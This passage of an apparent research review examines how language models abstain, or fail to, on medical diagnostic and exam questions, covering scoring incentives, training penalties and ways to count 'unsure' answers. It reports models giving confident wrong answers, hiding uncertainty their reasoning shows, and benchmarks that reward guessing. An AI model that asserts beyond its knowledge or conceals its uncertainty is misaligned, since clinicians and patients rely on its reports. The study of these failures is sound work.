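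The results depend heavily on the choice of questions. When Afrasyab removed the right answer from 200 MedMCQA questions, the same four models chose a wrong answer 25% to 41% of the time. Removing the background information from those questions produced apparent error rates of 86% to 92%. But MedMCQA questions are short, and many can still be answered without that information, so these higher rates reflect how badly the questions were altered more than how the models behave.

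### Stated confidence when the right answer is missing

A model that fails to abstain may still report low confidence in its choice. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Confidence Fails*, using 500 MedMCQA questions in August 2026. They replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked each model for an answer and a confidence rating.

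| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 63.2% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.8% | 18.6% |

The researchers also tested Llama-3, but its reported rates do not add up.

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many high-confidence errors. About 23% of GPT-5's wrong answers had a confidence rating above 80%, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's and nearly all of Mistral's. A doctor who saw GPT-5's confidence ratings would therefore have had a warning about most of its errors, but a hospital system that stored only the chosen answer would have lost that warning.

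The wording of the option may have lowered the abstention rates. It refers to missing clinical information, but the researchers removed an answer and left all the clinical information in place. In the example of the thirsty man, a model that recognises diabetes mellitus but doesn't find it in the list has enough information to make the diagnosis, so "insufficient information" is false, although it is still the safest option. This might partly explain why GPT-5, the most accurate model on the unaltered questions, abstained so rarely. A comparison with "None of the above" on the same questions would test that explanation.

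Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tried warning the models that a case might be incomplete. They kept the right answer in the list and added notes of increasing strength, up to an instruction to answer cautiously if uncertain. GPT-4o's mean confidence fell only from 90.9% to 89.5%. GPT-4o mini responded a little more, and its high-confidence errors fell from 24.8% to 16.2% of all answers.

The notes warned of missing facts without removing any from the cases, and the models answered about as accurately with the notes as without them. The researchers treat the models' stable confidence as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but ignoring such a warning is reasonable if no facts are missing. The experiment shows that a general warning does little to correct overconfidence, but it did not test how models react to a real gap in a record.

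### Does adding "I don't know" reduce errors?

MedAbstain and CLEAR seem to disagree about whether an option to abstain helps, but they base their conclusions on different comparisons. In MedAbstain, Machcha and colleagues conclude that the option makes models more uncertain and their behaviour safer. In CLEAR, Guo and colleagues report that adding "I don't know" can make models choose more wrong answers.

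| | MedAbstain | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the list | Yes | No |
| Options before the change | Diagnoses only | Wrong diagnoses and "None of the above" |
| Option added | Abstain | "I don't know" |
| Main evidence | Uncertainty and abstention rate | Share of wrong choices |

In MedAbstain, the model can abstain only by choosing the new option, so any use of it raises the abstention rate from zero. In CLEAR, the model could already reject the whole list, and "I don't know" gives it a second way to avoid a diagnosis.

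MedAbstain's measure of uncertainty also has a weakness. The measure comes from conformal prediction, a method that gives each question a set of answers intended to include the right one 90% of the time. A larger set indicates more uncertainty, but adding an option can enlarge the set even if the model is no more doubtful about the diagnoses. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4.1-nano's average set on MedQA grew from 5.0 answers to 6.0 only because the new option was added, since the set contained every available option both before and after.

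Wrong choices measure safety more directly, and MedAbstain's results on them are mixed. The earlier table shows that the option to abstain reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of wrong choices by 22 percentage points, barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's, and slightly increased Phi-4's.

In CLEAR, when both ways to abstain were available, the 17 models chose "I don't know" in only 5% to 9% of cases on average, depending on the question set, and a wrong diagnosis in 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time, but adding the option still changed how often it chose a wrong diagnosis.

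| Change in GPT-5.2's wrong choices | MedQA | JAMA cases |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | −2 points | +3 points |
| Reasoning step by step | +7 points | −6 points |

Some of these changes may be due to chance. With 400 questions, three percentage points are 12 answers, and the temperature was 0.7, so GPT-5.2 could have answered some questions differently on a second run. Chance is a less likely explanation for some of the smaller models, whose wrong choices rose by 10 to 30 points on MedQA and MedMCQA when they reasoned step by step. Without that reasoning, the same option reduced their errors.

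Both sets of results therefore support a narrower conclusion than either paper draws. An option to abstain can prevent many errors in one model and none in another, and it can also add errors. A hospital that wants to offer "unsure" would need to compare the number of wrong labels with and without it, using its own model and prompt.

### Abstaining on the harder questions

*Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, Levy and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models abstain more where they are less accurate, using 24,542 short questions generated from published research. Most questions were numerical, such as how often a disease causes a certain symptom, and offered ranges as answers. The others asked which findings or subtypes were most common in a disease. Every question included "I do not know" as an answer option.

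In tests of early 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 answered 96% of the numerical questions and Claude answered 64%. GPT-4 was correct on 57% of the questions it answered, and Claude on 61%. Claude thus abstained about nine times as often but was only slightly more accurate when it answered.

Avnat and colleagues compared medical disciplines and found no significant correlation between how often a model answered and how accurate it was. They conclude that a model's answer rate is not a reliable sign of its accuracy. The correlation was close to zero for Claude (0.12) but moderate for GPT-4 (0.43), and a comparison of more disciplines might have confirmed the GPT-4 correlation.

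Comparing disciplines can also miss differences between individual questions. GPT-4's accuracy, calculated from the reported totals, gives a rough indication of how hard the questions that Claude declined were. GPT-4 was right on 60% of the numerical questions that both models answered, but on only 51% of those that it answered and Claude declined. Claude therefore abstained on somewhat harder questions, but its abstentions were still inefficient because GPT-4 answered about half of those questions correctly. Claude also abstained on 36% of numerical questions but only 5% of the others, on which both models were more accurate.

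Two physicians and four medical students answered 100 of the numerical questions. They were right 82% of the time when they could abstain and 78% when they had to guess instead. The option to abstain raised Claude's accuracy on these questions from 59% to 64% and GPT-4's from 53% to 56%, but with so few questions, neither increase was statistically significant.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, the grading study mentioned earlier, ten physicians and nine models could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest.

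Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini agreed with the physicians more than any other model, and neither abstained in any of the 19,000 answers. Five other models abstained in about 0.5% of answers or less. The two smallest open models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, abstained most (6.4% and 4.2%) and agreed least with the physicians. Their abstentions were not well targeted either, since Qwen3-4B abstained slightly more on the easiest questions than on the hardest.

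Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, yet on the 200 questions that all ten physicians graded, it matched their majority verdict for 88% of the answers, about the same as an individual physician compared with the other nine. It also gave a definite grade to the other 12%, so it did not use "abstain" to flag any of its disagreements with the physicians.

### From examination questions to patients

The grading task has the same three choices as a yes, no or "unsure" diagnosis, but the models were judging written answers rather than patients. Most of the other tests differ more because they offer a list of diagnoses, from which a researcher can remove the right one. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, "None of the above" can never be correct because the patient either has the condition or doesn't. The high error rates in CLEAR therefore can't be applied directly to yes-or-no diagnosis.

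Removing a finding carries over to yes-or-no diagnosis, but it doesn't always make "unsure" the right answer. In the earlier screening example, answering "no" for everyone was right about 99% of the time without any test results. Whether the model should answer "no" or "unsure" then depends on how harmful a missed case would be, which an examination score doesn't reflect.

Afrasyab also tested the four newer models in free conversation, which is closer to how patients use chatbots. The test used 50 health conversations with the second half of the user's last message deleted. Besides abstaining, a good reply could ask for the missing information, point out the gap or weaken its conclusion. Four models judged whether each reply was appropriate or too confident.

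Judges from other companies rated 8% of Claude Opus 4.8's replies as overconfident, compared with 21% for Grok 4.3, 30% for GPT-5.5 and 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some of these figures depended strongly on the choice of judge. GPT-5.5, for example, marked only 14% of its own replies as overconfident.

Clinicians were stricter than most of the model judges. Two independent clinicians reviewed 50 of the replies and judged 52% and 70% appropriate, while the four models approved between 66% and 84% of them. The clinicians' disagreement shows that it isn't always obvious when a reply needs more caution. Some of the automatic deletions were also faulty, as Afrasyab judged that 14 of the 33 shortened conversations behind these replies could still be answered. However, the clinicians approved 46% and 68% of the 28 replies to medical questions with an important gap, so the faulty deletions do not explain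 most of the overconfidence.

Few tests offer models an "unsure" option when asking about individual patients, and their results vary as much as those from exam questions. In the tests described earlier, two of the three models that read dental X-rays never chose "unable to determine", while Qwen 3.8 27B abstained in 32% of evidence states when its only other option was to give a diagnosis.

A direct test would ask a model about real patients whose diagnosis is known and let it answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". The model would see each patient's record twice, once in full and once without a decisive finding. For the 50-year-old woman in the diabetes data, researchers could delete the glucose value and see whether the answer changed from "yes" to "unsure". They would also need to test the same record with only an unimportant detail deleted, because a model that answered "unsure" after any deletion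 would not be responding to the loss of evidence.

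## Why some systems assert and others hedge

Current models differ widely in how often they abstain, even on the same questions. In February 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave four models 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test without telling the models how answers would be scored (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). The shares below are calculated from the reported scores, which are rounded.

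| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

The questions tested general knowledge, not diagnosis, but all four models received the same prompt. Claude seems to have declined the questions it was less likely to get right. When the researchers told it to guess if unsure, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it probably answered about a quarter of the previously declined questions correctly, compared with 55% of those it had answered without being told to guess.

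A factor that affects all models alike, such as the usual way of scoring tests, could explain why models abstain so little, but not the gap between Claude and Gemini. That gap must come from a difference in their training, their developers' aims or their settings.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns on average

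p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

while "I don't know" earns 0. A guess therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for any beliefs a model might have about the answer. They argue that it helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to prevent this.

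The incentive to guess rather than abstain is especially strong in yes-or-no diagnosis. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, but one that picks yes or no at random will be right half the time.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. The average score for answering is then

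p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if the expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above zero, where p is the model's chance of being right and t is the confidence threshold. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A wrong answer loses 3 points at a threshold of 75% (the 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake) and 9 points at 90%.

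*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) derives the same rule from a different scoring scale. A right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so an answer with probability p of being right earns p − t on average. The paper cautions that such a rule gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate p.

A small penalty for wrong answers doesn't make abstaining the better choice on a yes-or-no question. One of the two labels always has a probability of at least 50%, so picking the likelier label scores at least as well on average as abstaining unless the penalty exceeds one point. If a model puts the 50-year-old woman's probability of diabetes at 60%, answering yes earns an average of 0.2 points with a penalty of 1 and loses an average of 0.6 with a penalty of 3. This arithmetic treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, but they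 seldom are.

### From test scores to behaviour

Test scores can influence a model because developers use them to choose training data, methods and versions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

In a 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested how a simple safeguard affects accuracy scores. GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced its wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but also reduced its right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a change that removed two-thirds of the errors. The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise caution, but it didn't measure how often developers have rejected such changes.

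OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that these errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Replying to the 2025 paper in an article carried by ScienceAlert, Xing argues that commercial incentives would still favour fast, overconfident replies even if researchers reformed the benchmarks. Xing's reasons are that users want confident answers to any question and that checking whether an answer is certain enough takes extra computing power.

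Both arguments concern pressures that all developers face, but two models from the same company show how much models can still differ under those pressures. The table gives their results on SimpleQA, first with no mention of scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
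| Right, told to guess | 20.2% | 21.8% |
| No answer, told to guess | 0.4% | 1.5% |

GPT-5-mini and o4-mini had similar knowledge, since their accuracy was similar when both had to guess, but they differed in what they did when unsure. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though GPT-5-mini often abstains and had lower accuracy under standard scoring. Accuracy benchmarks and market demand did not prevent this release, so they better explain why models generally tend to answer than how any particular model behaves.

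### Penalties during training

A stronger test is to train the same model several times and change only the penalty for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) did this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn higher rewards. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer received a penalty that varied from run to run.

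The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles. With no penalty for wrong answers, it almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, its errors fell below 2%, and it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. The researchers had to adjust some training settings for the run without a penalty, but the runs with penalties all used the same settings.

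The results for a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics were less dramatic.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The small penalty nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by about one percentage point. The large penalty lowered errors by a further 3.5 points but lowered right answers by about 25 points, so most of the additional abstentions were on problems the model could have solved.

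Mohamadi and colleagues report the same kind of trade-off on questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It also appeared on US licensing questions that the model had not trained on. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also finds, mainly in mathematics, that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controls the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

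These experiments show that differences in scoring during training can cause systems to behave differently. Two companies could start with equally capable models and, by choosing different penalties, end up with one that asserts and one that abstains. This explanation is only a guess for Claude and Gemini, because the experiments used small open models and don't show how commercial ones were rewarded.

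### Penalties in the prompt

Telling a model about a penalty after it has been trained has much less effect. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, science and medicine, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer was 1, 5, 25 or 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of the questions wrong, and the size of the penalty made almost no difference.

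Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models for their confidence, to see whether it guided the decision to answer. When the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 or more, a model should abstain unless its confidence is at least 91%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, but at these penalties its decisions matched what that confidence implied in only 26% of cases.

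The researchers then applied the rule themselves, discarding each answer whose stated confidence was too low. This improved the scores of all ten models in their main comparison, which they take as evidence that the models' confidence contains useful information that the models don't use. But all ten scores remained below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher than any of them. Much of the improvement on these questions probably came from answering fewer of them.

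The 2026 results of Kalai and colleagues seem to conflict with both studies. The four models they tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, although at penalties of 3 and 9 they still answered so often that abstaining every time would have scored higher. The type of question may explain the conflict. SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, while the other two studies relied mostly on problems that require reasoning, where a model can always produce a plausible solution. GPT-5-mini's results fit this explanation, since it left most SimpleQA questions unanswered but rarely abstained on the exam. Testing the same models on both question types with the same prompts would show whether the explanation is correct.

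Diagnosis is more like the reasoning problems, because a case description nearly always supports some diagnosis. A doctor should therefore not expect a warning such as "mistakes here are very costly" to make a model abstain in proportion to the danger.

### Preference training

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to be useful. The later stages usually include examples of good replies and preference training, which rewards the kind of reply that people rate more highly.

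The best-known evidence that later training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues reprint its plots for multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probability that GPT-4 gave to an option closely matched how often that option was right, but the match was clearly worse afterwards.

Training a model to predict text rewards accurate probabilities, because a model that is consistently overconfident could lower its training error by becoming less confident. Preference training lacks this correction, so if people prefer firm answers to hesitant ones, it will favour firmness whether or not the answer is right.

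GPT-4 is now only of historical interest, and the plots covered its token probabilities, not what it wrote. Wang and colleagues cite another 2023 study in which the stated confidence of preference-trained models was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Preference training may therefore make token probabilities less reliable but leave stated confidence usable.

Its effect on abstention also seems to differ from its effect on calibration. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose makers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example replies and then on preferences generally made the model better at abstaining on unanswerable questions. The main exception was questions that lacked necessary context, where training on example replies sharply reduced abstention. This exception matters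 for medicine because a diagnostic question lacks necessary context when the patient's record is missing a decisive test result. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few examples of missing context.

### Reasoning training

Many newer models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and learn to write out long reasoning before they answer. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the same scoring that favors guessing over abstaining.

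AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often models recognised such questions. They used a smaller language model as the judge, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, one study compared a version of DeepSeek R1 and s1.1, both reasoning models, with the ordinary models they were built on, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects of the training, and s1.1 abstained less often when it should have, even though it answered more of the answerable questions correctly. In Tülu 3, too, only the training stage with checkable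 answers reduced abstention.

The models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models have some internal signal of whether a problem is solvable, but their answers don't report it. A doctor who sees only the final "yes" would miss the uncertainty in the reasoning.

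AbstentionBench included one medical dataset, MediQ, on which some models almost never abstained when they should have. Model size made almost no difference to abstention across the whole benchmark.

All the models in that comparison are now obsolete, and reasoning training may not have the same effect in newer ones. The four 2026 models in Afrasyab's test ran mostly at high reasoning settings and still abstained on most of the altered licensing questions. The reward used in training probably matters more than the reasoning. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward small open models for correctly predicting whether they could solve a problem or should pass it on. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B's score for these predictions rose from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, and it solved as many problems as before.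 Prompting alone had not achieved this.

Reasoning training can therefore explain some differences between systems, since developers use different amounts of it and different rewards. The evidence for an effect is good for the two pairs of 2025 models and for Tülu 3, but indirect for current commercial models.

### A lean towards yes or no

Some models may favour one label regardless of the patient. This bias can be treated as a constant that multiplies the odds. If the evidence supports a 40% probability of diabetes, the odds are 2 to 3, and the model should answer no. A bias that doubles the odds makes them 4 to 3, or 57%, so the model answers yes. Patients with clear evidence keep the same label, so the bias mainly changes answers in borderline cases.

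Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, compared how often five models answered yes to the same questions. They wrote 60 short medical dilemmas, each ending in a question about a proposed action, and gave each one to every model three times. The prompt required a yes or no and a confidence from 0 to 1.

| Model | Yes answers | Median confidence |
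|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.7% | 0.80 |

DeepSeek-R1's odds of answering yes were four times those of Llama-3-8B. Nearly all of this range comes from Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and the other four models did not differ significantly from one another. GPT-5 and Gemini had identical yes rates but quite different confidence, so a model's yes rate is a poor guide to its confidence.

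These results are only tentative evidence about diagnosis. In the study, a yes meant approving an action, and the researchers defined no correct answers, so a low yes rate could reflect a fixed tendency to say no or a considered objection to many of the proposals. A cautious model might also answer the two tasks in opposite ways, saying no to a risky treatment but yes to a possible cancer, because missing a cancer would be worse than ordering another test.

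More direct evidence from the diagnostic studies described earlier suggests that a lean is often specific to the condition. GPT-4o missed most of the people with depression but labelled most people without autism as autistic. A single constant for each model could not produce both errors. A lean affects which label a model gives, but it does not explain why one model gives a label and another abstains.

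### What developers publish

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, ranks a right answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, call this ranking vague. It allows very different systems, depending on how much abstaining is worth. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If abstaining is worth 0.1, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 10%, but if abstaining is worth 0.9, it should answer only when that chance exceeds 90%.

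Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a more specific measure: a net score that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, which discourages wild guesses about facts but, as shown above, gives no reason to abstain from a yes-or-no question. Google has put more weight on accuracy, at least in its publicity. Kalai and colleagues cite its Gemini 3 announcement as an example of making accuracy the headline result on SimpleQA.

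The published measures are consistent with the opening table, where Claude abstained most and Gemini least. But the net score appears in a document about a later Claude model, and a comparison of a few companies cannot show that the choice of measure caused the difference. Companies may also choose the measure that makes their model look best.

OpenAI's health benchmark, HealthBench, scores replies on criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation, rather than giving a single right-or-wrong grade. A reply gains or loses points for each criterion it meets, so it can earn credit for asking for a missing test result or expressing suitable doubt. But because the points are added together, a thorough reply can still score fairly well even if it is too confident or too hesitant.

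Developers' published aims also may not match what patients see. Sharma and colleagues found a steep fall in medical disclaimers, which suggests that training or product rules changed, but they measured the models' output, not the companies' decisions. Developers may have removed the disclaimers deliberately, or preference training may have removed them because people rated direct answers more highly.

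### Prompts and settings

The same model can switch from abstaining to asserting when the prompt changes, as GPT-5-mini did when told to make a best guess.

Instructions can also make models abstain more. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that, in a 50-question test, an instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering any question they should have declined, but both also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise raised abstention with a system prompt (a standing instruction that the user normally doesn't see) that described when a model should not answer.

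These instructions worked when warnings of a 100-point penalty did not, probably because they name something the model can look for in the question, such as missing evidence. To respond to a penalty, the model has to work out a confidence threshold, estimate its own chance of being right, and compare the two. No one has tested this explanation directly.

A larger change to the product can have a larger effect. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework intended to make medical models ask for context and express doubt. With BODHI, one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question rose from under 8% to 97%, and another's rose from zero to about 74%. The researchers have tested it only on written cases, and asking more questions does not by itself mean better diagnoses.

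The answer format also affects whether a system hedges. A program that accepts only HIGH or LOW removes nearly every chance to express doubt, but a strict format does not always force an answer. In the ethics study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused one of the 60 cases in all three runs despite the instruction to answer yes or no. The wording of an abstention option can also affect how often a model chooses it. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about twice as often as "I don't know".

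Reasoning effort has a less predictable effect. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Changing the effort setting on OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects. Differences between companies' models can therefore reflect their settings as well as the models themselves. For instance, in the test with separate options for asking and deferring, GPT 5.6 Terra ran with reasoning switched off, while the other two models ran with it on.

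### Tested and inferred causes

The best-tested causes are the reward used in training and the wording of the prompt, because researchers have changed each while keeping the model the same. Changing either can make a model that asserts abstain instead. The evidence on reasoning training is nearly as direct, but it comes from a few open models that are now out of date.

The influence of benchmarks on developers is an inference, as are the roles of market demand and published policies. The proof that guessing raises benchmark scores is sound, but nobody has shown how much of any commercial model's behaviour results from this incentive. There is little evidence outside particular tasks that models generally lean towards yes or no.

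None of these experiments let a model answer yes, no or "unsure" about real patients, and the medical exam questions are the closest substitute. If one system labels the 50-year-old woman and another doesn't, a hospital should first give both the same prompt, answer options and reasoning settings. Only a difference that remains after that can be due to the models themselves.

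## Measuring abstention together with error

If two systems still behave differently after a hospital has matched their prompts and settings, the hospital has to compare both their errors and their abstentions to decide which one serves its patients better. Counting errors alone isn't enough, because a system that answered "unsure" for every patient would make none. The way the hospital scores "unsure" can change the result as much as the choice of system does.

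### A table with three answers

Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the condition. System A always answers yes or no, while System B may also answer "unsure".

| | A: yes | A: no | B: yes | B: no | B: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition (50) | 40 | 10 | 28 | 2 | 20 |
| Without the condition (950) | 95 | 855 | 30 | 740 | 180 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 58 | 742 | 200 |

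Four rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | "unsure" answers / all patients | 0% | 20% |
| Coverage | labelled patients / all patients | 100% | 80% |
| Selective error rate | wrong labels / labelled patients | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Errors among all patients | wrong labels / all patients | 10.5% | 3.2% |

The selective error rate tells a doctor who has just received a label how far to trust it. To estimate how many patients it will mislabel, a hospital needs the share of errors among all patients, which equals the selective error rate multiplied by coverage. A system can lower this share by making better judgements or by answering less often.

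The error rate among all cases and the selective error rate can move in opposite directions. In Yang and Wu's test of Qwen 3.8 27B, replacing the option to abstain with options to ask and defer cut wrong diagnoses from 16% to 15% of all cases. But Qwen also made fewer diagnoses, so its selective error rate rose from 23% to 28%. A paired test suggests that the small drop in wrong diagnoses could easily be chance (p = 0.86), while the drop in correct ones was probably real (p = 0.0006). Reporting only the errors among all cases would have shown a slight improvement.

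### How to score "unsure"

Sensitivity and specificity allow for only two answers, so a researcher reporting them for System B has to decide how to treat its 200 "unsure" answers. Depending on that decision, B looks much better or much worse than A.

| Treatment of "unsure" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 28/30 = 93% | 740/770 = 96% |
| Counted as no | 28/50 = 56% | 920/950 = 97% |
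| Counted as a referral | 48/50 = 96% | 740/950 = 78% |
| System A, for comparison | 40/50 = 80% | 855/950 = 90% |

Dropping the "unsure" answers shows how good B's labels are, but not how well the screening programme works, because the calculation then leaves out 20 of the 50 sick people.

Counting "unsure" as no shows what happens if nobody follows up on that answer, for instance when people using a chatbot at home take it as a reason to do nothing. Every sick person who gets an "unsure" is then a missed case, and B detects 28 of the 50 sick people.

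If "unsure" counts as a referral, everyone with that answer gets another test. The hospital then misses only two sick people but calls back 210 healthy people, 180 of them because the model answered "unsure".

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, argue that no single way to handle inconclusive results is best and that researchers should base their analysis on how clinicians will use the test. Their main example is a CT scan for bladder cancer in 747 patients. The scan was inconclusive for 10 patients with cancer and 101 without.

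| Treatment of inconclusive scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of positive results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Counted as positive | 95% | 83% | 58% |

The hospital was considering the scan as a replacement for an examination with a flexible scope. Patients with an inconclusive scan would still have needed a rigid scope, because missing a cancer is so harmful. The lower row is therefore the one that shows what patients would have gone through, because nobody could have offered a test with the near-perfect figures in the upper row.

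Such omissions used to be common. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies of diagnostic tests and found that only 35% of the studies adequately reported whether they had inconclusive results.

B's 96% referral figure assumes that the follow-up finds all 20 sick people who got an "unsure". If it finds 15 of them, the programme detects 43 of 50, or 86%. The doctor who does the follow-up may also react to the abstention. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who diagnosed the cause of hospital patients' shortness of breath. Their accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% when they saw inaccurate predictions, and 64% when the system withheld uncertain ones. Withholding predictions undid most of the harm but changed the pattern of the clinicians' mistakes, so a hospital can't assume that its doctors will handle an "unsure" case as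 they would without the system.

### Counting every "unsure" as an error

A stricter convention counts every "unsure" as wrong, as a missed case if the person is sick and a false alarm if not. B then gets the worst figure from each column, a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 78%.

This rule comes from research on heart CT scans, some of which doctors cannot interpret. Schütz (2013), in *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, a thesis based on a 2012 paper by Schuetz and colleagues, pooled 26 studies with 2,298 patients. Including the unreadable scans lowered the pooled sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7% and the positive likelihood ratio from 9.1 to 4.4. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends the same approach because dropping unclear results can leave a study with only the extreme cases.

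Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, object that the strict rule makes tests look worse than they are. In their simulations, where 10% of results were unreadable, the rule underestimated sensitivity and specificity by about 12% of their true values. Dropping the unreadable results gave nearly correct estimates.

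Their simulations assume that, among people with the same disease status, a result that would have been wrong is no more likely to be missing than one that would have been right. That may hold when a scan fails because the patient moved. It does not hold for a model that abstains well, because such a model is more likely to answer "unsure" when its label would have been wrong. Dropping its "unsure" answers therefore overstates how accurate it would be if it had to label everyone.

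For a language model, the strict rule is best used as a lower bound. No hospital would treat "unsure" as a "no" for sick patients and a "yes" for healthy ones, because it doesn't yet know which patients are sick. But if B still beat A under this rule, no other way of scoring "unsure" could reverse the result.

Some missing labels should be left out of the table. Shinkins and colleagues separate invalid results, such as a contaminated urine sample, from valid but inconclusive ones, such as a hormone level between the normal and abnormal ranges. Repeating the test may give a usable result after contamination, but a borderline hormone level should stay borderline. By analogy, a garbled reply or a policy refusal is invalid, while an "unsure" for lack of evidence is valid but inconclusive. Shinkins and colleagues advise reporting invalid results separately, with their causes, and checking whether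 these results are more common in people with the disease.

### Whether abstention is selective

B's low selective error rate doesn't show that it abstained on the right patients. To test this, the hospital can run B again without the "unsure" option, as in the exam tests, and compare the two sets of answers patient by patient.

Suppose B turns out to agree with A on everyone when it has to answer. Its 200 abstentions then removed these labels:

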